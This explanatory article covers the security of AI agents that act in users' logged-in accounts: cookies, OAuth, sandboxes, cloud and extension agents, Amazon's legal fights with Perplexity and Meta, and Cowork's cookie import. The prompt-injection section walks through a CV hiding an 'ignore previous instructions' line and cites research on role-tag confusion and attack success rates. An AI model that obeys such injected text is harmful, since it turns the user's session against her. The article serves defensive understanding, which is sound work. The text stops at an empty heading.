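# AI agents with access to logged-in accounts: the security of browser extensions, desktop agents and sandboxes

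## What are sessions, credentials and sandboxes?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop to carry out tasks rather than only describe how to do them. A user who wants to move a dental appointment can ask an agent to open the clinic's website, find the booking, pick a free slot and press the button. Much of the work people would like to hand over requires access to accounts like this one, including mail, calendars, shops, banks and shared documents. Some agents run in an extension in the user's own browser or in a program on the user's computer, while others run on a separate machine that holds only what it receives. In each case, an attacker would want to use the same access that makes the agent useful. The extent of that access depends on logins, cookies, access tokens and the barriers that browsers put between sites, most of which are older than agents.

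### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call into a prompt, the text sent to the model. The model then produces either a final reply to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model gives a final reply.

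A browser agent runs the same loop with different tools. At each step, the software converts the current page into a form the model can process, the model returns actions such as navigate, click or type, and the software performs them in the browser (Hossen, 2026, *The Agent Clicks Approve*). Agents that control a whole desktop work from screenshots. With Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model Claude receives these and returns keystrokes and mouse clicks at pixel coordinates, which the developer's program executes.

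The model reaches websites and disks only through ordinary software, whose developer can have it block an action or ask the user first. One problem is that whatever the agent reads while it works, including a stranger's email or a product review, goes into the same prompt as the user's request.

### From password to session cookie

When someone signs in to webmail, she enters her password and a one-time code from her phone, and the server checks both. These are credentials, meaning anything that proves identity to a service. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, mostly keeps no memory from one request to the next, so without another mechanism the server would have to ask for the password and code again at every click. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, advises against that because people who must keep presenting credentials look for workarounds.

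Instead the server starts a session. It generates a random secret and sends it to her browser in a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and returns with later requests to that site. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the draft of the next cookie standard, gives the example of a session identifier named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. This value is sixteen hexadecimal digits, or 64 bits, the shortest session secret NIST allows. The server uses the value to look up its own record of who signed in, so the cookie need not contain her name, password or code.

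From then on, the cookie replaces both the password and the code. Security engineers call such a secret a bearer token, because whoever bears it gets in. Encrypting or signing the cookie's contents does not stop an attacker from moving the cookie to another browser or reusing it later, according to *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the cookie standard that the new draft would replace. Two-factor login does not stop malware that copies cookies either, because the malware acts after the user has logged in. According to Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*, the stolen cookies keep working even after antivirus software has removed the malware.

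Sites can limit what a session cookie allows and for how long. NIST requires two time limits, one that ends a session after a period of inactivity and one that ends it after a fixed time regardless of activity, and it allows services to monitor sessions for signs of fraud. A bank can also ask for a new code before a large transfer. But the cookie mechanism doesn't require any of these measures, and for most clicks on most sites the cookie is the server's only evidence of who sent the request.

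A newer scheme makes stolen cookies much less useful. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how Chrome can create a pair of cryptographic keys in the computer's security chip, from which no one can export the private key. The server issues only short-lived cookies and renews them only if Chrome proves that it still has that key, so a cookie copied to another machine soon stops working. On 28 May 2026, Google turned the feature on by default for users of its Workspace office suite in Chrome on Windows (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Other websites have to add support on their own servers. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant fall in session theft where the protection is in place, but give no figure.

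This solves only part of the problem for agents. The scheme ties a session to a machine but does not verify who or what is operating that machine. An agent working in the user's own browser can use the bound session just as the user can, because the browser handles the proof in the background. An attacker who can steer that agent does not need to steal the cookie.

### Tokens with narrower powers

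A program with a user's session cookie can usually do anything she can do in the account. In webmail, for example, it could read years of messages, send new ones, and perhaps change the forwarding address.

OAuth, a common standard for letting one application act in another service, allows narrower access. The user sees a consent page that names the application, the account it would access and the scope, meaning what it would be allowed to do there. If she approves, the service gives the application an access token without revealing her password. A scheduling tool might receive a token that only lets it read her calendar, and the server would reject a request to send mail with that token.

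An OAuth token often gives an application less power than a session would, but how much less depends on the scope. Some services offer only coarse choices, and a user in a hurry may approve whatever is on the page. NIST also notes that an access token, and the refresh token an application uses to get new ones, may remain valid long after the user's session has ended and she has left. Logging out of webmail therefore does not necessarily cut off a tool she connected earlier. For the same reason, NIST forbids services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present.

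### What the browser keeps apart

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program inside it can reach. It may be a container, which isolates a group of programs on a shared operating system, or a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. Every modern browser also has its own sandbox. When someone opens an unfamiliar web page, their computer runs code that a stranger wrote, and the browser's sandbox stops that code from directly accessing the device.

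That protects the computer from the page, but it doesn't protect her bank. For that, browsers use the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin reading or changing pages from another. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), host (such as bank.com) and port number that distinguishes one site from another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, use the standard example of a user with bank.com open in one tab and attacker.com in the next. The attacker's script runs in the same browser, but it can't read her balance, alter the bank's page or take the bank's cookie. Even if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in a frame, neither page can read the other. This is why people can leave their bank's site open and browse the rest of the web with reasonable confidence.

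The arrangement has long had a gap. The hostile page cannot read the bank's page, but it can make the browser send the bank a request, for instance by submitting a form, and the browser may attach the user's cookie. The bank then receives an instruction written by the attacker but carrying the user's proof of identity. Barth traces the problem to what he calls ambient authority, in which the web address in the request identifies what to act on, the cookie supplies the permission, and the two can come from different people. Web developers have defences, such as a secret value in each genuine form that the server checks, and cookie settings that stop the browser from sending a cookie with many requests that start on other sites.

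An agent can also get around this separation by operating the browser as a person would. The same-origin policy restricts scripts inside pages, but it does not stop a user from reading a figure in one tab and typing it into another, and the agent has much the same freedom. Hossen describes the agent as a channel between origins that the browser would otherwise keep apart. This matters only if a hostile page can influence what the agent does.

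### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter's software gives a model a CV and asks it to score whether the CV meets the requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has directed a system he has no access to.

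SQL injection, the older attack in the title, looks similar. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, in a parameterised query, so the database cannot treat the input as a command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and that text includes both the instructions and the data.

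Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of the prompt in tags that give its role (user, tool output, the model's own reasoning) and training the model to give some roles more weight than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work as intended. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

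They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the tags and 85% when they tagged the entire conversation as the user's words. Inside the model, the style of the text had more effect than the tags. Tests on other models showed the same pattern for text written like a user's request but tagged as a tool's output, which is the case that matters most to a browser agent.

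A further experiment suggests that style is one cause of the failure. Ye and colleagues wrote attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning, then had another model rephrase them, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic phrasing. The attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence about how current models tell roles apart, but it does not prove that no future model could do better. David C says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". Anthropic trains Claude to resist injected commands and scans screenshots for them, but still warns developers that the model will sometimes follow instructions on a webpage over theirs.

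### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the place for his debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

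The user never had the right to overwrite that file, but he got the compiler, which did, to overwrite it for him. The compiler ran with what Hardy called "authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and the staff who installed it, and it had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party and is tricked by another into using it for them.

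The obvious fixes had drawbacks. If the compiler refused to write to the billing file, someone would have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file, and a ban on writing to the whole directory would block users with good reason to write there. Hardy proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is a single item that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who wanted output in a particular file would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, and the user in the story had none for the billing file.

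A signed-in agent fits the description closely. As Hossen explains, the session supplies the authority, while the page the agent is reading can supply the button to press or the address to enter. The service receives a request with a valid session and carries it out. But the agent is a different kind of deputy from the one at Tymshare. Hardy's compiler did exactly what its code specified, and once engineers understood the flaw, they could redesign the system around it. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", one that its designers should expect to be fooled some of the time, and concludes that they should limit what it can do when that happens. A narrow OAuth token limits what an attacker can do through a fooled agent, although it doesn't make the agent harder to fool.

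### Where an agent runs, and whose accounts it can act in

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach on the machine around it. People often describe an agent as safe because it runs in a sandbox, but the sandbox may not limit whose accounts the agent can act in.

Anthropic's sample setup for screen control runs inside a container with its own virtual display and its own copy of the Firefox browser. An agent in the container can't see the files on the user's laptop unless someone shares them. Yet Anthropic warns that using the tool in applications that require login raises the risk of harm from prompt injection. The container doesn't prevent this harm even when it works as intended. The user's mail, for example, is stored on the mail provider's servers, so an agent that has signed in can follow an injected instruction to forward messages by sending a normal request in a valid session.

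Codex has a similar division within a single agent. Its sandbox covers the tool that runs commands on the computer but, as Bolin explains, not tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. A user could confine the agent's commands to one project folder and still connect the agent to her company's calendar.

Conversely, an agent can run directly on a laptop in a fresh browser that isn't signed in to anything, so it has no session to misuse. But the laptop has other browsers on it, and Ackerman and colleagues note that sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep their cookies. An agent with equally broad access to the computer could use those cookies to get into the user's accounts, even though she never signed it in to any of them.

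## Why do useful agents need the user's logged-in accounts?

Never giving an agent a logged-in session would prevent it from misusing the user's accounts, but it would also leave the agent able to do little ordinary office work.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an agent to collect last month's invoices from five suppliers and enter them in the accounting system. Each supplier posts the invoice on its customer portal and emails a notice when it is ready.

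| Step | Without a login |
|---|---|
| Search the firm's mail for notices of new invoices | Fails |
| Find the web address of each supplier's portal | Works, because the address is public |
| Open the billing page and download the invoice | Fails at all five portals |
| Read the number, date, tax and total from the file | Works if someone supplies the file |
| Check the accounting system for duplicates and a matching order | Fails |
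| Enter the bill and attach the file | Fails, and needs permission to write as well as read |
| Query a wrong charge through a supplier's public contact form | Works, though the reply goes to the firm's mailbox |

Without logged-in accounts, four of the seven steps fail, and the other three achieve little on their own. The whole job needs access to seven accounts: the mailbox, the five portals and the accounting system. A more capable model would not get any further, because the billing page on a typical portal has the same address for every customer and shows no invoices without a logged-in session.

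Many other errands need no account, such as comparing prices, checking opening hours or finding a flight. Shoppers so far use agents mostly to research products and rarely let them buy, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). An agent needs a login when a task involves the user's own records or commits her to something, as paying a bill does.

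### OpenAI's cloud browser before and after sign-in

For some weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI offered an agent that worked without access to the user's logged-in accounts. ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT meant for longer office tasks, included a cloud browser, which the agent controlled and which ran on OpenAI's servers with its own cookies. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives the rules as of July. The browser worked only on public pages. It did not accept passwords, use a password manager or make payments, and the task stopped if a site required any of these. It could save cookies, but OpenAI said they would not let it sign in.

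OpenAI suggested tasks that fitted these limits, such as checking whether a restaurant had a table or asking businesses for quotes through public forms. It also suggested tracking a package using details from a connected email account and the courier's public tracking page. That task depends on an account, but the agent reached the email through a separate connection, not through the browser. Given the bookkeeper's job, the July browser could have found all five supplier portals but got no further than their login pages.

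OpenAI added a form that lets the user sign the cloud browser in to a site without showing the model her password. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the change to 25 August. The session then persists on OpenAI's computer. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* (2026), a comparison of nine products, quotes OpenAI's later documentation, which describes a browser on a separate computer in the cloud with "its own cookies, browser data, and signed-in sessions". The agent's browser already ran on a remote machine before the change, but the agent could now use it to act in the user's own accounts.

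OpenAI said several times in its July instructions that the browser could not sign in "at launch", which suggests it already planned to add sign-in. Adding it is therefore weak evidence that users had tried the public-only version and found it inadequate. But OpenAI decided within weeks that account access was worth the extra risk.

In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a reviewer tried the new version a day after its release, hoping to use it for routine account work such as checking website analytics and seeing whether sponsors had booked podcast slots. The feature did not work at all in Safari on the reviewer's Mac. Some sites' security measures prevented the login, and at other times the screen froze when the reviewer had to take over. On an iPhone, the reviewer was able to log in to a site with a simple username and password, and to Apple's affiliate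 dashboard after solving several rounds of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. Once signed in, the agent found and analysed the data as asked. This was one person's test of a new feature. OpenAI may since have fixed the frozen screens, but it does not control the sites' security measures.

### Connectors, fresh browsers and separate accounts

A connector links an agent to a service through the service's programming interface, and the user authorises it with a token instead of a browser session. Where a connector exists, it is often the better choice, because a token can grant narrower permissions than a session and the agent doesn't have to navigate a page designed for people. OpenAI advises users to choose a connected app over the cloud browser whenever the app can do the task directly.

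But a connector can reach only a service that offers an interface. The bookkeeper's mail and accounting system probably have one, but a regional packaging wholesaler may offer its customers only web pages. Even a long list of connectors leaves gaps. Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal agent, can connect to more than 6,000 outside apps, and Anthropic still gave it its own browser in a cloud-based virtual machine, as The Indian Express reports. OpenAI's guidance on its own products, which *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* also quotes, is to use a dedicated integration if there is one and the user's own browser when a task needs a signed-in page.

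A connector also gives the agent authenticated access, meaning the agent can act in an account as its signed-in user. A hostile message in the firm's mail can therefore reach the agent through a connector too.

An agent using a fresh browser, without the user's cookies, has to log in first. Even if the user supplies her password, the site may require a one-time code sent to her phone, which the agent doesn't have. The site may also present a CAPTCHA or block automated visitors altogether. Cursor, Devin, Replit and ChatGPT Work therefore stream the remote browser to the user's screen, according to *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live*, so that she can complete the login or CAPTCHA herself and hand control back. This works, and the remote browser stays separate from the one on her laptop, which has dozens of other accounts open, but the remote browser now holds a session for the account she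 logged in to.

The security firm Trail of Bits reached a similar view after attacking several browsers with built-in agents. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* recommends that an agent's tools run in a separate browser and never authenticate as the user. The firm considers this effective, because the agent then can't pull private data from signed-in sites or act on them, but also restrictive, because it removes much of the convenience that attracts people to these browsers. Asking the user to log in again inside the separate browser restores some of that convenience but adds friction. Trail of Bits also finds it restrictive to replace general tools with one tool for each service, such as a dedicated Gmail tool, since an agent might need dozens of them and would still struggle with an uncommon service. The firm's concession that isolation makes agents less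 convenient is credible because it had just shown how badly agents with shared sessions can fail, which gave it good reason to recommend isolation.

Another possibility is to give the agent its own accounts, as a firm would for a new employee. This suits services built for teams. The bookkeeper's employer could add the agent to the accounting system as a user who may draft bills but not pay them, and the system's log would then separate the agent's entries from hers. On other services, a new account would lack what the agent needs. The phone company's invoices belong to the firm's account, so the agent can see them only if the phone company lets a customer add a second user. A new account with an online shop would have no order history, saved address or right to return last week's purchase.

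The bookkeeper could also download the five invoices herself and put them in a folder for the agent, which would then need no portal login. This may be sensible for five invoices a month, but with two hundred, downloading them is most of the work she wanted to hand over. For the larger job, the agent could realistically use connectors for the mail and the accounting system, and signed-in sessions for the portals.

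### How an agent can identify itself to a site

A site's operator may want to know whether the customer or a piece of software is sending requests, but a session cookie doesn't show this. Browsers include a line of text with each request that names the browser, but any program can copy that line, so it doesn't prove what sent the request.

Web Bot Auth is a cryptographic method for proving who sent a web request. It uses RFC 9421, an internet standard for digitally signing web requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how the cloud browser uses Web Bot Auth. OpenAI keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address. The browser adds three headers to every request. One identifies ChatGPT as the sender, another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, and the third contains the signature. The site, or the firewall in front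 of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's system, because only someone with OpenAI's private key could have produced it.

Like the session cookie, the signature does not prove that the user wanted the action, and a hijacked agent's requests still carry valid signatures.

The site's operator decides what to do with this information. Sites hosted on Vercel recognise the cloud browser and let it through without extra configuration. On Akamai and Cloudflare, two large networks that deliver and protect websites, an operator can write a rule that admits the browser, but could also use the same identifier to block it. This creates an incentive for agents not to identify themselves, since doing so makes them easy to block, while an agent that looks like an ordinary copy of Chrome may get in. When OpenAI introduced a payment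 feature for its agents in November, it warned buyers that some websites may not support purchases by agents (*Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, 2026).

### Why Amazon blocked Muse

Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026 to handle errands such as shopping and booking appointments. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Customers who had sent Muse to shop saw a pop-up warning that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the terms they had accepted.

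*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's reasons for the block. Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would visit its shop, that the agent does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. It also accused Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta did not respond to reporters about the block, but it had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because these go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. The two companies' statements about credentials can both be true, because Amazon objects to a third party storing its customers' passwords, while Meta says that the agent can't read the stored passwords.

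Amazon argues more broadly that an app that buys from a business on a customer's behalf should operate openly and let the business decide whether to take part. Its spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, where she said a business normally has to opt in. Amazon's own tool for buying from other companies' sites identifies itself but includes brands unless they opt out, according to the company's account in Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

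Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse. It builds its own shopping agents, and The Business Times notes that a rival's agent could send buyers to other shops, costing Amazon sales and advertising revenue. Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

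### Amazon v. Perplexity

A block works only if the site can recognise the agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading its attempts to identify Comet. Amazon also argued that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon sued four days later.

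It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on California's equivalent. The CFAA prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, so the court had to consider whose authorisation counts when an agent enters a customer's account with the customer's agreement but without the shop's.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (order quoted in Search Engine Journal). The order barred Perplexity from using any AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. It also barred Perplexity from creating accounts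 for agents, so Perplexity could not have avoided the ban by giving the Assistant its own account. Chesney delayed the order for a week, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Within that week, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold pending an appeal (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

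The appeal depended on how Comet works. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser on her computer then carries them out and exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity argued that none of its computers had entered Amazon's, and that any intention to reach a checkout page belonged to the user who had asked for the purchase. It likened the Assistant to autofill entering an address for her, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. Amazon replied that autofill doesn't decide where to go next, whereas Perplexity's servers directed each step, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. Amazon had already argued in the lower court that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the data, even when the traffic passes through a user's computer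 (MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025)).

The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August and lifted the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The judges found that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, because only the user's browser does. They also rejected the idea that Perplexity was using the Assistant as its own means of entry, holding that the user accesses Amazon "with the help of the Assistant". The CFAA concerns access by a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool.

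The judges also worried about users, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. On Amazon's reading, a customer who sent an agent to its store might have been helping to commit a crime. Together with Mozilla and others, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). EFF reports that the court found EFF's explanation of the system the clearest.

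The requests came from the user's device, which settled the first of the court's two questions. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that this also let the judges distinguish an earlier case, in which Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that entered users' accounts with the users' permission. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, concludes from the case that companies should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

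A cloud browser makes that kind of connection. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* argues that its provider would face the opposite facts in court, since the requests come from the provider's machines. This seems right on the court's first question. On the second, a provider could still argue that the user is the one gaining access and the cloud browser is her tool, and the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on that. So keeping the agent off the user's computer may improve her security but could weaken the provider's legal defence.

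The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and left open other claims, including tort claims. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its customer terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, points out that Amazon might therefore pursue the users instead. He sees a hard trade-off. If every site can make its wishes legally binding, people risk liability for ordinary browsing whenever they haven't checked the terms. But site owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic, and Amazon had said plainly that it did not want these agents.

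Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with Perplexity's own servers, as Constantin reports. Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

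*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 1 December 2026) reports that in the latest ruling the judge dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August decision relied on the fact that the browser contacts Amazon from the user's own machine. If the phone version sends its requests by a different route, that reasoning may not protect it.

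## Where can an agent run, and what can it reach from each place?

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet depended on which computer contacted Amazon. The computer an agent runs on also affects what else it can reach. A user's own computer or phone, which security engineers call an endpoint, holds her files, browser profile and any accounts she has left open. An agent on a provider's server starts without access to any of these.

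Agents commonly run in one of six arrangements, which range from having almost no access to the user's device to controlling its screen. Anthropic and OpenAI between them offer all six.

| Arrangement and product | Where pages are rendered | Where the session is kept | What else is in reach | Works with the computer off? | How to end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server sandbox: Claude Cowork, cloud session | On the user's computer, if she connects a browser | In that browser; the sandbox holds only short-lived tokens | Connected apps and attached files | Yes, except for steps that need the computer | Disconnect the app |
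| Cloud browser: ChatGPT Work | On a remote computer | In the cloud browser's own cookies | Connected apps | Yes | Clear the site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings |
| Local virtual machine: Claude Cowork, local session | In the user's Chrome, outside the virtual machine | In the user's Chrome | The folder she shares | No | Stop sharing the folder and remove the Chrome extension |
| Built-in browser: Claude Cowork | In the desktop app | In the app's own cookies, on her computer | Connected apps and attached folders | No | Clear the built-in browser's data |
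| Extension agent: Claude in Chrome | In the user's Chrome | In her Chrome profile | Every site she is signed in to there | No | Remove the extension |
| Desktop agent: ChatGPT's Computer plugin | In whatever app is on the screen | In that app | Documents and settings in the apps she allows | No | Withdraw permission for the app |

### On the provider's servers

In an ordinary chat, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The container has no access to the user's files, and its own files disappear after the session, according to gu-log's *How Anthropic Contains Claude* (2026), which summarises an engineering post by Anthropic. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, can also run on the company's servers. When it runs there, it saves the files Claude delivers but not its other working files, and it keeps working after the user closes her computer, according to Anthropic's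 *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. It needs a connection to the Claude app on her desktop to use her folders, Chrome browser or screen.

An agent on a temporary machine can still have broad access to an account. In a cloud session, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can reach every repository that the connected GitHub account can access. Anthropic warns that installing Claude's GitHub app on only a few repositories does not narrow this access, so a team that wants a limit has to set it on GitHub. Any change the agent makes to a repository remains even if the machine is deleted after the session.

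A cloud browser lasts longer because it is meant to stay signed in. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser starts with no logins, so the user has to sign in to each site, and OpenAI keeps the session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. At first, the agent can reach far fewer accounts than one in the user's everyday browser, but each task that needs a login may add another.

### On the user's computer

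Anthropic originally ran Cowork in a virtual machine on the user's own computer and shared only a folder she selected. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic chose a stronger barrier than Claude Code's because Cowork's intended users were less likely to be able to judge whether a command was safe. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that the agent browsed outside the virtual machine, through the user's real Chrome, with her cookies and sessions. It could therefore open any account she was signed in to, even though it could see only one folder on her disk. Anthropic still offers local sessions to some users, but the newest version of Cowork, which is merged with ordinary chat, runs tasks only in the cloud.

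A built-in browser sits inside the agent's desktop app and has its own cookies. Anthropic added one to Cowork in August 2026 that opens in a panel beside the task. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* says the desktop app must be open and online for Claude to use this browser, even though the rest of the session runs in the cloud. Any site the user signs in to there remains available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. ChatGPT's desktop app has a similar browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends it for public pages and work the user wants to keep inside the app, and the company's Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing sessions.

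An agent in a browser extension has access to the user's logged-in sessions from the start. Claude in Chrome shares the browser's login state and can open any site where the user is already signed in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*. The user grants the extension broad permissions when installing it. Those listed in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* include one that lets Claude read the text of web pages and another, named "debugger" in Chrome, that lets it control the browser.

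A desktop agent can also work outside the browser. ChatGPT's Computer plugin reads the screen, clicks and types in the desktop apps the user allows, for example to find over-budget categories in a spreadsheet (OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*). Anthropic gave Claude similar control of Macs in March 2026. Claude uses a connected app such as Slack or a calendar if it can, and otherwise asks permission to operate the program directly (Shrivastava 2026, *Anthropic's Claude can now browse apps on your desktop to automate tasks*). The user can send a task from her phone for Claude to carry out on her computer.

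These two products ask for permission one app at a time. A desktop agent that works through commands and files may have access to much more. In July 2026, users discovered that xAI's command-line tool, grok, could upload the entire directory they started it in. One user who had run it in a home directory reported seeing it upload SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), a password manager's database, documents and photos (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). xAI disabled the feature, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who controlled a tool with that access could have taken the same files.

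A single setting can give an agent that runs in the cloud access to the user's own computer. xAI's personal agent, Grok Bot, works on a cloud computer, but it can run commands on the user's desktop if she allows it, and by default it asks each time. She can also route its web traffic through her own connection, which helps with sites that block cloud computers (xAI's *Frequently asked questions*). OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, likewise have no access to the user's device unless she connects it.

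### Copying a login from one browser to another

A separate browser starts without any sessions, which is good for security but tedious for a user with many accounts to sign in to. Cowork can instead copy sessions from another browser on the user's computer. When the built-in browser first opens, she can click "Import cookies", choose the browser to copy from and select the sites she wants. Because a cookie is a bearer token, the copied session works without the password or the one-time code. On sites that use the device-bound sessions Ackerman and colleagues describe, an imported cookie will probably soon stop working, because the second browser doesn't hold the key.

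Within a few months, Anthropic changed which sites were selected by default. When it launched the browser in August 2026, it left out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chose to include them (Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*). Single sign-on lets a user enter many services with one login, such as a company account. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* also described these sites as unchecked by default. By November, Anthropic had changed its help page to read "Every site in the list starts selected". According to the page, the list labels banking, email and sign-in provider sites and puts them first.

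Accepting the default in August kept a user's most sensitive sessions out of the agent's browser, but accepting it in November copied them in. The labels make those sites easier to notice only if she reads the list before confirming. The new default is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice on the same page, which strongly discourages using the browser for sensitive matters such as financial accounts or medical information. Anthropic blocks Claude from high-risk sites, so the agent may never be able to use some of the imported sessions. Mail and single sign-on sessions need particular care because many other services use them to log a user in or reset her password.

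Cookie import is also on by default under Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, except in organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. An administrator can turn cookie import off for everyone in the organisation.

Cowork's import moves cookies between two browsers on the same computer. Other products copy more data or send it to another machine. OpenAI's Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, could import saved passwords and browsing history from Chrome (OpenAI's *Setting up the Atlas browser*). A stolen password can be worse than a stolen cookie because it still works after the session expires, at least on sites that don't require a second factor. Browser Use Cloud, a service for developers, uploads a whole Chrome profile to its servers, including saved passwords, according to *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live*.

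Devin, a coding agent, leaves saved passwords out of the profiles it stores in the cloud. Its documentation, quoted in *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live*, therefore says that a profile carries "session state, not credentials". A session cookie is itself a credential, though a more limited one than a password, because it expires and a thief can't try it on other sites as he could a reused password.

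### Several agents on one computer

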